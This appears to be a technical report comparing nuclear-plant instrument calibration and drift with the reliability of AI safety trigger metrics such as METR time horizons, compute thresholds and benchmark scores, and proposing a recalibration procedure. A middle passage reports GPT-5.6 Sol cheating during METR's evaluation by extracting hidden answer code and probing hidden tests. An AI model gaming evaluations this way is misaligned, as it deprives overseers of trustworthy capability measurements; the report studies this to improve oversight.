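The company decided to calibrate only one of the four safety channels at each outage, in rotation. It phased this in by leaving one channel uncalibrated at the 2005 outage, two in 2006 and three from 2008. The plant would then calibrate each transmitter manually at least once every four cycles, or eight years with 24-month cycles. If monitoring showed that one transmitter was outside its limit, the plant would calibrate all the redundant transmitters in that group. British regulators also required the plant to develop its own expertise, to have people, not only software, make the decisions, and to inspect the transmitters and their sensing lines regularly.

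At the first outage, monitoring showed that 80 percent of the candidate transmitters had stayed within calibration throughout the cycle. The plant calibrated 10 percent anyway as a precaution and skipped the other 70 percent. Hashemian gives the number skipped as 26, so there were probably only about 37 candidates. The remaining 20 percent is well above the 5 percent that usually drifted out of tolerance in a cycle, so the monitoring may have flagged some healthy transmitters, although its limits differed from those for manual calibration.

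Unnecessary calibrations cost money, but missing a drifting transmitter is more serious. Before the trial, Hashemian compared the monitoring method with manual calibrations of the same transmitters and reported nearly 100 percent agreement. Yet the report has a chapter on cases in which monitoring of flow, pressure and level transmitters appeared to give the less cautious answer. An independent comparison would carry more weight, because Hashemian's company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), developed the system.

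The risk analysis in the report contains an error. British Energy estimated how often the reactor core would melt if the protection system became less reliable:

| Chance that the protection system fails when needed | Core melts per year | Increase printed in the report | Increase from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000209 | – | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000240 | 0.15% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000378 | 1.80% | 81% |

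The report uses the printed figure to calculate a worst-case increase of 0.0000008 a year, but the table gives 0.0000169, about twenty times as much. This does not overturn the case for longer intervals, because the report assumes that a badly planned extension would increase the risk from transmitter failures by at most a factor of four. Even a tenfold loss of reliability in the whole protection system adds only 15 percent, although that is much more than the report claims.

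### Drift that all the channels share

On-line monitoring measures differences between channels. If all four transmitters drift upwards by 0.5 percent, the estimate also rises by 0.5 percent, so no channel's deviation from it changes. The computer cannot distinguish this drift from a real rise in pressure.

The high-flux channels at Davis-Besse show how this could happen. All four drifted downwards over about 30 months without adjustment, by an average of 0.0055 V. An engineer who could only compare each channel with their average would have seen deviations of +0.0015, +0.0035, −0.0005 and −0.0045 V, and would have missed the shared fall of 0.0055 V, which was larger than any of these. The technicians could measure it because they tested each channel with a known signal.

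If three of four channels drift together, parity-space averaging can make the accurate channel appear to have drifted, because the other three agree and get all the weight. Sizewell B's rule of calibrating the whole group protects against this, provided the deviation is large enough to trigger the rule.

When all four channels drift together, the plant depends on the one channel it calibrates at each outage to detect the drift. Suppose a technician applies a known pressure to that channel, finds that it reads 0.5 percent high and resets it. If only that channel had drifted, monitoring would already have shown it reading above the others, and after the reset it would agree with them. If all four had drifted together, it would have agreed with the others before the outage and would now read 0.5 percent below them.

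A faulty test gauge would produce the same pattern, so the technician should repeat the test with a second gauge. This is still better than calibrating all four channels with one bad gauge, which would leave them all wrong by the same amount and in agreement with each other. In the 1995 report, Hashemian evaluates another option, a reference channel that technicians calibrate before and after every fuel cycle.

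The rotation also produces drift records from very long intervals, which most plants lack. A transmitter that has gone eight years without adjustment gives a direct measurement of eight-year drift, without a projection rule. There are fewer of these records, though, and a shared drift that begins just after an outage can still go unnoticed until the next one. Hashemian reports no evidence of transmitters at Sizewell B drifting systematically in the same direction.

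### Approval and use in the United States

The NRC approved the general approach in July 2000, with fourteen conditions. No US plant had used it to extend calibration intervals by the end of 2006, and only one, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, had applied. Each plant needed its own licence amendment, and many already calibrated transmitters while the reactor was running, so they had less to gain from shorter outages. The U.S. Department of Energy's *AMS Corporation* (2018) adds that the industry found a few of the conditions too restrictive and expensive. Electricité de France, by contrast, had used similar techniques for more than a decade by 2006.

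The department then paid for work on these obstacles. AMS submitted a new report on its method to the NRC in July 2020, and the agency's staff audited the supporting documents. The NRC approved the report in August 2021, according to *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (Shumaker, 2023).

AMS has since announced the first use of the approved method at a US nuclear site. The plant can now schedule calibrations of its pressure, level and flow transmitters according to their monitored condition instead of a fixed interval.

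## How the readings of AI trigger metrics shift

Some AI developers and governments have rules that resemble a reactor trip, in that a measurement of an AI system or its training triggers a required action. Few of these rules require a pause, but one that did would need the same kinds of measurement, with the same faults.

### Existing and proposed triggers

Developers set capability levels in their safety frameworks. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a Critical level for AI self-improvement. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached this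 level.

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a trigger metric. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" above $10^{26}$. Crossing either threshold creates duties such as reporting serious incidents, but does not require a pause.

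Another possible trigger is the speed of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up the development of its successors.

The reading of any of these metrics can become misleading in two ways, and neither is the same as real progress:

| What changed | In a reactor | In an AI metric | What needs correcting |
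|---|---|---|---|
| The measured quantity | Pressure rises | A new model can do longer tasks | Nothing, and the trigger should act if the reading crosses it |
| The measurement | The transmitter drifts | Testers score cheating differently | The reading |
| What the reading implies | Radiation makes the vessel's steel more brittle, so the same pressure is less safe | Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute | The trigger value |

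Only a change in the measurement corresponds to instrument drift, and the two are only roughly alike. A transmitter drifts by itself, usually slowly, whereas an AI metric more often jumps, because testers have changed something or a new model behaves in a way the test's designers did not expect.

### Tasks that are too short

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve that can be written as

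$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task of length $t$, $b$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The suite had too few long tasks. Even after enlarging it, METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among 228.

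Suppose that ten 16-hour tasks alone determine a model's horizon, and that $b$ is 1. If the model completes seven of them, its horizon is 37 hours. Eight successes give 64 hours, and nine give 144, so one more success can more than double the reading. If the model completes all ten, the curve has no finite horizon.

METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add less information than six separate tasks would. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Similarly, the six readings from each test at Davis-Besse added less information than six independent readings would have.

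The uncertainty was already large below 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons were doubling about every four months, so the interval spans more than a year of progress. A trigger set at 24 hours would fall inside it, so the measurement could not show whether the model had reached the trigger.

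A saturated benchmark is easy to mistake for a steady one, because its top score hardly changes while AI systems keep improving. Similarly, a pressure transmitter calibrated from 1700 to 2500 psig cannot show how far the pressure has risen above 2500, so a plant puts its trip setpoint well inside the range.

METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so the 16-hour limit applies to the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks of about a work week and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a suite that could measure horizons four times as long as today's best would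 run out of range in about seven months. The full title of METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The human times are also less certain for longer tasks. Cotra notes that METR more often has to estimate these times instead of measuring them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data to see how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

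As with a voltmeter that always reads high, the error cancels in the change between two readings but not in a comparison with a setpoint. A trigger based on how fast horizons grow would therefore be fairly safe from it. A trigger set at a particular horizon could act almost five months early or late, assuming a doubling time of four months. (Statistical choices matter too, and METR (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent.)

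### How to score a model that cheats

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on what counted as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic harness, the software through which a model takes a test.

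The same runs gave three very different time horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. With a doubling time of four months, that gap is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. A trigger set at 24 hours would have fired under two of the three rules.

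None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have completed honestly, while counting it as a success gives full credit for a task the model may have been unable to do. Discarding the attempt left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It also assumes that a model cheats about equally often on tasks it can and cannot do, which seems unlikely.

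METR's usual rule can also make a newer model look no better than an older one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If a model cheats more, its reading falls even if its skill has not changed. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions also affects the cheating rate, so two testers who word these differently could get different horizons from the same tasks and scoring rule.

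METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment about the Critical level on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. This was probably the best evidence available, but part of the case for not acting came from the company whose model METR was testing. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

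### The harness around the model

A harness gives the model its tools, passes its actions to the test and controls how much of a long session the model can see at once. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model and the questions stay the same.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

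The model did not change, so the gap of 37 percentage points cannot be progress. All of it would have looked like progress, though, if a tester had used the plain harness for last year's model and the richer one for this year's.

It is harder to say which score a trigger should use. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. But people can use Astra with OpenAI's features, so the higher score may be closer to what the whole system can do. If a trigger is meant to guard against what people could do with a model, a low score on a plain harness gives false reassurance. A better harness released after the test could also make the system more capable without new training. That would be a real change in the AI system, but a tester who measured only the model would record it as a change in the test.

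METR's time horizons raise a smaller version of this question. METR uses a separate set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness for each model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its usual harness for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Adapting the harness helps show what each model can do, but part of the difference between two models' time horizons may come from how well the testers adapted it.

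### Faulty questions

Benchmarks also contain mistakes, and correcting them changes the scores. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI released a corrected version after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5 percent. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the corrections could account for some of the rise.

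A rough calculation suggests that this part is small. If the 42 percent applied equally to the hardest tier, 21 of its 50 problems had errors. The best model at launch solved two or three. Even if all 21 flawed problems were impossible to get right, three correct answers out of the other 29 would be only about 10 percent, so nearly all the rise must come from better AI systems.

If the same errors had all caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent on the old set, and a trigger set at 60 percent could never have fired. Faulty questions can therefore have almost no effect while scores are low but disable a trigger as scores approach the maximum.

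SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, had errors that could make scores too low or too high. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (82 problems) had test cases that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which could raise their scores without making them better programmers.

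The figure of 138 problems implies that the full test has 500. In an invented example, a model fixes 380 of the 500, for a score of 76 percent, and fails all 82 faulty ones. If the testers remove the faulty problems, the score rises to 91 percent, although the model's answers are the same.

OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, so its audit was likely to find tests that were too strict but would probably miss tests that were too lenient. Models would rarely fail a lenient test because it would let wrong solutions pass. Choosing problems this way is like checking a plant's test gauge only after an instrument has failed its calibration.

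### How fast AI research is speeding up

An acceleration trigger compares two rates of progress, so an error in either rate can trigger it falsely or keep it from triggering. The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

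The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

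If a rule required action at a doubling, this measurement would not settle whether the company had to act. Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's safety framework and thought the company had already crossed the framework's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The figure also depends on which models are in the data. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Including them is sensible if the aim is to learn how fast the company is moving. But an outsider who saw the figure rise from 1.7 to 1.9 might think research had sped up between the two reports, when the main difference was in the data.

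METR also warned that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. If it was 20 percent below normal, the acceleration compared with a normal period would be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. A baseline that moves forward each year would instead understate a lasting acceleration. If progress doubled in speed and stayed there, the ratio would fall back to 1 once the faster years became the baseline.

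Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If the assessment contains a mistake like those in FENOC's published drift calculation, readers of the public version will probably not find it.

OpenAI's internal measure is simpler, but it can rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers naturally give them more of the work that agents do well. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent. In a breakdown by type of task, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these two types, the average would be 52 percent. If three-quarters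 of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 65.5 percent.

### A fixed compute threshold

Compute has these problems to a lesser degree. If developers count operations the same way each year, $10^{26}$ operations is the same amount next year as it is now, but developers can train a more capable model with it as training methods improve.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated how fast this happens from models released between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is what their range would mean for a model that first needed $10^{26}$ operations:

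| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

In every row, a developer could match the original model after two years and stay well below California's threshold. At five months, the developer would also be below the European threshold.

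The true rate of efficiency gain may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), could attribute a total gain of less than 100 times between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that work at any scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Much of the remaining gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, so the largest developers benefit most. A single correction for efficiency would therefore be more accurate for some developers than for others.

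Both estimates describe a period that ended in 2023, and progress has probably sped up since. METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. If the halving time fell from eight months to four, the gain over two years would be 64-fold instead of 8-fold.

The measurement is still accurate, so recalibration would not solve this. Legislators would have to lower the threshold, much as a plant revises its pressure limits when the vessel becomes more brittle. They might also have reasons to raise it, because the same capability can become less dangerous over time. For example, a model that can find flaws in widely used software is less dangerous once people have repaired them.

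### Measuring what the compute produced

One alternative is to measure the result of training instead of its cost. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training:

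$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Here $L$ is the model's total prediction error on a text, and $N$ is the number of tokens, the pieces the software divides the text into. Lower perplexity is better. A more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if the compute stays the same, so this metric would reflect improvements that a compute threshold doesn't measure.

Perplexity depends partly on how a model's software divides text into tokens. Suppose that two models have the same total error of 1,000 on a text. If one model's software divides the text into 500 tokens and the other's into 400, their perplexities are $e^2$, or 7.4, and $e^{2.5}$, or 12.2. The second model looks much worse, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this difference, but models may also differ in how closely their training data resemble the test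 text.

The meaning of a given perplexity has changed too. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly an artefact, and OpenAI concedes its test set was small. But if the graph is roughly right, the reading of a perplexity trigger would hardly have changed during three years of large improvements.

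### The same horizon can imply a different danger

How much danger a time horizon implies depends on the model's other abilities. METR's original tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could check the answers. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart is a poor guide to real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's time horizons might activate too early.

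METR's November update partly supports him. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But the models are improving at this too. METR rated designs by recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

A model with a one-week horizon and poor judgment still needs people to choose its research tasks and recognise bad results, but a later model with the same horizon and good judgment might do much of that work itself. If developers set their trigger based on the first model, it would trip too late for the second, even if both horizons were measured exactly.

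## Applying as-found and as-left records to an AI trigger metric

When testers change how they measure AI systems, a trigger set on the old readings may trip too early or too late on the new ones. Nuclear plants handle a similar problem by recording an instrument's reading before and after each adjustment. Testers could likewise record an AI metric before and after each change in how it is measured, using a few fixed models in place of the technician's test signal.

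### Existing proposals

Several groups want updatable thresholds, but none seems to have published a procedure for carrying a trigger over from one version of a metric to the next.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for all developers and a shared way to measure them. For automated AI research, it proposes quantifying AI progress, establishing a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. This would make companies easier to compare, but a change to the shared test would still shift every company's reading at once.

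The closest thing to a written recalibration procedure comes from business management. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) scores how suitable tasks in financial-services IT are for AI. Every six months, assessors rescore at least a fifth of the tasks using the current AI model. If the average on any part of the score has shifted by more than 0.5, a little over two standard errors, they reassess everything. The schedule and written limit are useful, but because assessors use the current model, the shift includes real progress in AI as well as any drift in the test. They would need to rescore with the same model to isolate the test's drift.

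Comparisons with older models are already common. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes tests that judge a new model's relative risk by comparing it with previously evaluated models. METR's template for developers' safety policies goes further by defining some thresholds relative to the leading models of early 2024.

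### The procedure

A tester who wants to change a trigger metric could proceed as follows:

1. Write down everything that can move the reading, including the tasks, their human times, the harness, the prompts, the scoring rule for cheating and the formula that turns scores into a reading. Save the raw results of every run.
2. Choose several anchor models, which are fixed AI models that testers can run under both the old and the new method. Include some with readings near the trigger, and secure access to them for later.
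3. Run the anchors under the old method once more, then under the new one.
4. Record both readings for every anchor, with a reason for any that is missing.
5. Calculate how far each anchor's reading shifted. The average shift is the bias, and the standard deviation of the shifts is the scatter.
6. Restate the trigger for the new method before anyone uses that method on a new model.

The order of the last steps matters most, because a developer that already knows how its newest model scores under the new method can argue for whichever restatement leaves the model below the trigger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says more generally that people should agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, not debate them during it.

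People have already agreed on thresholds in advance, compared new models with old ones, and rerun old models on a new test. The steps that are new in this report are treating the readings as as-found and as-left values, applying a tolerance factor to them, and restating the trigger from the result. Nobody has tried the whole procedure on a real AI trigger.

A second run under the old method lets testers separate drift from their own adjustment, which the anchors' old readings alone would not. Suppose an anchor model read 100 minutes when version 1 of a metric came into use. A year later, version 1 gives 110 minutes for the same model, and version 2 gives 130. The change from 100 to 110 is drift, and the change from 110 to 130 is the testers' adjustment. If developers set a 240-minute trigger when version 1 was new, the equivalent under version 2 is 240 × 130/100 = 312 minutes. Using only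 the two recent readings would give 240 × 130/110 ≈ 284 minutes, which is too low because it ignores the drift.

Drift of this kind seems to occur. METR first gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 162 minutes, in a report that used the figure to judge the model's risk. A table METR published in January 2026 gives 173 minutes for the same model under version 1.0 of the metric. The difference is only 7 percent, but the metric's version had not formally changed.

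### METR's old and new readings

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizons with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and switched to different software for running the tests. It also remeasured 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and its comparison table has both readings for seven of those 14.

Horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to measure a shift in doublings:

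$$r = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{new reading}}{\text{old reading}}\right)$$

If horizons double every four months, each doubling is worth four months of progress. The readings for the seven models are as follows:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Shift (doublings) | Shift (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 | +2.5 |
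| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +0.10 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 | −2.5 |

If the trigger were set at three hours (180 minutes), GPT-5 would have been below it under version 1.0, at 138 minutes, and above it under version 1.1, at 214 minutes. The model was the same, so the change in method alone would have tripped the trigger.

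The five newer models all shifted up, by 23 percent on average, while both versions of GPT-4 shifted down. These shifts nearly cancel, so the average across all seven models is only −0.06 doublings, or −4 percent. A pressure transmitter can similarly read low at the bottom of its range and high at the top, so technicians check it at several points. For a three-hour trigger, the newer models are the relevant reference points.

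The five anchors' average shift of 0.295 doublings would move the trigger from 180 minutes to 221. GPT-5 would then be just below the trigger, as it was under version 1.0. But this result depends on including GPT-5 itself as an anchor. The other four alone would give a trigger of 208 minutes, and GPT-5 would trip it.

The five shifts have a standard deviation of 0.21 doublings, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their average corresponds to a trigger between 184 and 266 minutes. This range understates the uncertainty, because these five were chosen after it was clear that they had moved together.

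METR checked whether the new readings fell within the old confidence intervals, and they generally did, but this is a weak test of whether a trigger still works. The old interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so its reading could have quadrupled and still passed. The intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely different set of tasks, but most of the tasks in version 1.0 are also in version 1.1. The two readings therefore share much of their uncertainty, and the shared part cancels out of their ratio.

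### Changing one thing at a time

Version 1.1 changed both the tasks and the software, so the pairs in the table cannot show which change moved a reading. METR separated the two effects for a few models. The reading for OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 to 116 minutes with the new tasks on the old software, then to 119 on the new software, which suggests that the tasks caused nearly all of the increase.

On the old tasks, however, the same software switch lowered o3's reading from 94 minutes to 78. METR ran five models this way. GPT-4o's reading fell by 35 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 34 percent. The average change was −6 percent, which is well within chance. The scatter was 0.39 doublings, more than the 0.21 from the full version change. With only five models in each group, that difference could also be due to chance, but it is a reason to suspect that 0.21 is too low.

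METR also compared each model's results task by task, which is a more sensitive test than comparing horizons. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old software. A tester who kept only the final horizons could not have made this comparison.

### Test equating and linked benchmarks

Examination boards face the same problem when they replace one form of a test with another. They use test equating, which finds the score on the new form that corresponds to each score on the old one. In one common design, the same group of people takes both forms, and anchor models correspond to that group.

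The simplest method moves every score by the average shift. Linear equating also adjusts for a difference in spread:

$$y = \bar{y} + \frac{s_y}{s_x}(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the logarithms of the old and new readings, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ and standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$. For METR's seven models, the ratio of the standard deviations is 1.27, and a 180-minute trigger becomes 245 minutes. Moving the trigger by the average shift of all seven would give 173 minutes. The straight line fits badly at the top of the range, where it predicts 446 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 320. Averaging the shifts of the five newer models is cruder but probably better for this trigger.

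The wider spread also affects any trigger based on the speed of progress. Under version 1.1, older models scored lower and newer ones higher, so METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That makes growth look 26 percent faster, although the AI systems had not changed. The growth rate shifted because the error varied along the scale. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would have cancelled out.

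An examination board normally builds both forms of a test to the same specification and can compare results from hundreds or thousands of people. METR had seven published pairs, and it thinks its new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its two versions therefore measure slightly different things, and the restated trigger is only approximately equivalent to the original.

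Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link many different benchmarks in one calculation. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This resembles item response theory, which testing specialists use to estimate the difficulty of individual questions and the ability of the people who answer them. Ho and colleagues use whole-benchmark scores instead, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

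In an invented example, an anchor model scores 90 percent on an old benchmark and 20 percent on its replacement, and $\alpha$ is 1 for both. The model's capability is then 2.20 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 1.39 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 3.58 units harder. A trigger at 95 percent on the old benchmark is 2.94 units above that benchmark's difficulty. The same capability is 0.64 units below the new benchmark's difficulty, which gives a score of about 35 percent. A tester with only one anchor has to assume the new benchmark's slope, but could estimate it with a second anchor.

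Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method depends on overlap between benchmarks, so they dropped any AI model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also had to fix the scale, so they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The choice was arbitrary, but keeping it fixed makes different runs comparable.

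They found a strong relationship between their capability scores and METR's time horizons, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The relationship is more useful for studying long trends than for setting or restating a particular trigger without rerunning models. Their formula gives Claude Opus 4 a horizon of 43 minutes, half of METR's version 1.0 reading, and an error of one doubling corresponds to four months of progress.

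### The March correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind its horizons. A penalty in the calculation had made each AI model's success curve too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. METR says the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

Nobody had to run any AI model again for this, because METR had the raw results and could recalculate every horizon from them. (The January readings come from before the correction, so both columns of the earlier table include the mistake, and some of it cancels in the ratios.)

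METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, at about 14.5 hours. The correction eleven days later lowered the reading to 11 hours 59 minutes. A 12-hour trigger would have tripped on the original reading, but the corrected one was a minute below the threshold.

Whether to change the trigger then depends on why developers chose 12 hours. If they chose it because a 12-hour task is dangerous in itself, they should keep it and accept the corrected reading. If they chose it from existing models' readings, those readings contained the same mistake, and the equivalent trigger is about 9.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 would still be above it. Developers should therefore record the reason for a trigger along with its value.

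The same conversion into months makes other differences in METR's readings easier to compare:

| Change in method | Effect on the reading | Months at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| March correction, largest effect | −20% | 1.3 |
| Different curve for recent models, largest effect | −35% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks | 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding cheating attempts instead of failing them | 11.3 h to 71 h | 10.6 |

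These figures scale with the doubling time. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the 20 percent correction would correspond to about 2.3 months instead of 1.3.

### Margin and how often to recheck

A reactor's setpoint is some distance from the analytical limit because the instrument may be wrong. An AI trigger needs extra margin because capabilities keep growing between tests and while people are deciding what to do. In doublings, the margin is roughly

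$$m = e + \frac{I + R}{T}$$

where $e$ is the measurement error, $I$ is the time between tests, $R$ is the time needed to finish a test and act on it, and $T$ is the doubling time. Growth goes in only one direction, so it is safer to add it to the error directly than to combine the two by the square-root rule.

Suppose that a developer must act before horizons reach 40 hours. METR says a time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so one month is a reasonable guess for testing and acting. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two either way, or one doubling. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be set as follows:

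| Measurement error | Time between tests | Margin (doublings) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 3 months | 2.0 | 10 hours |
| Factor of 2 | 1 month | 1.5 | 14 hours |
| Factor of 1.4 | 3 months | 1.5 | 14 hours |
| Factor of 1.4 | 1 month | 1.0 | 20 hours |

Halving the error, measured in doublings, helps as much here as testing every month instead of every three months. Many users of METR's figures may allow too little margin for this error. A lead author on METR's original paper wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

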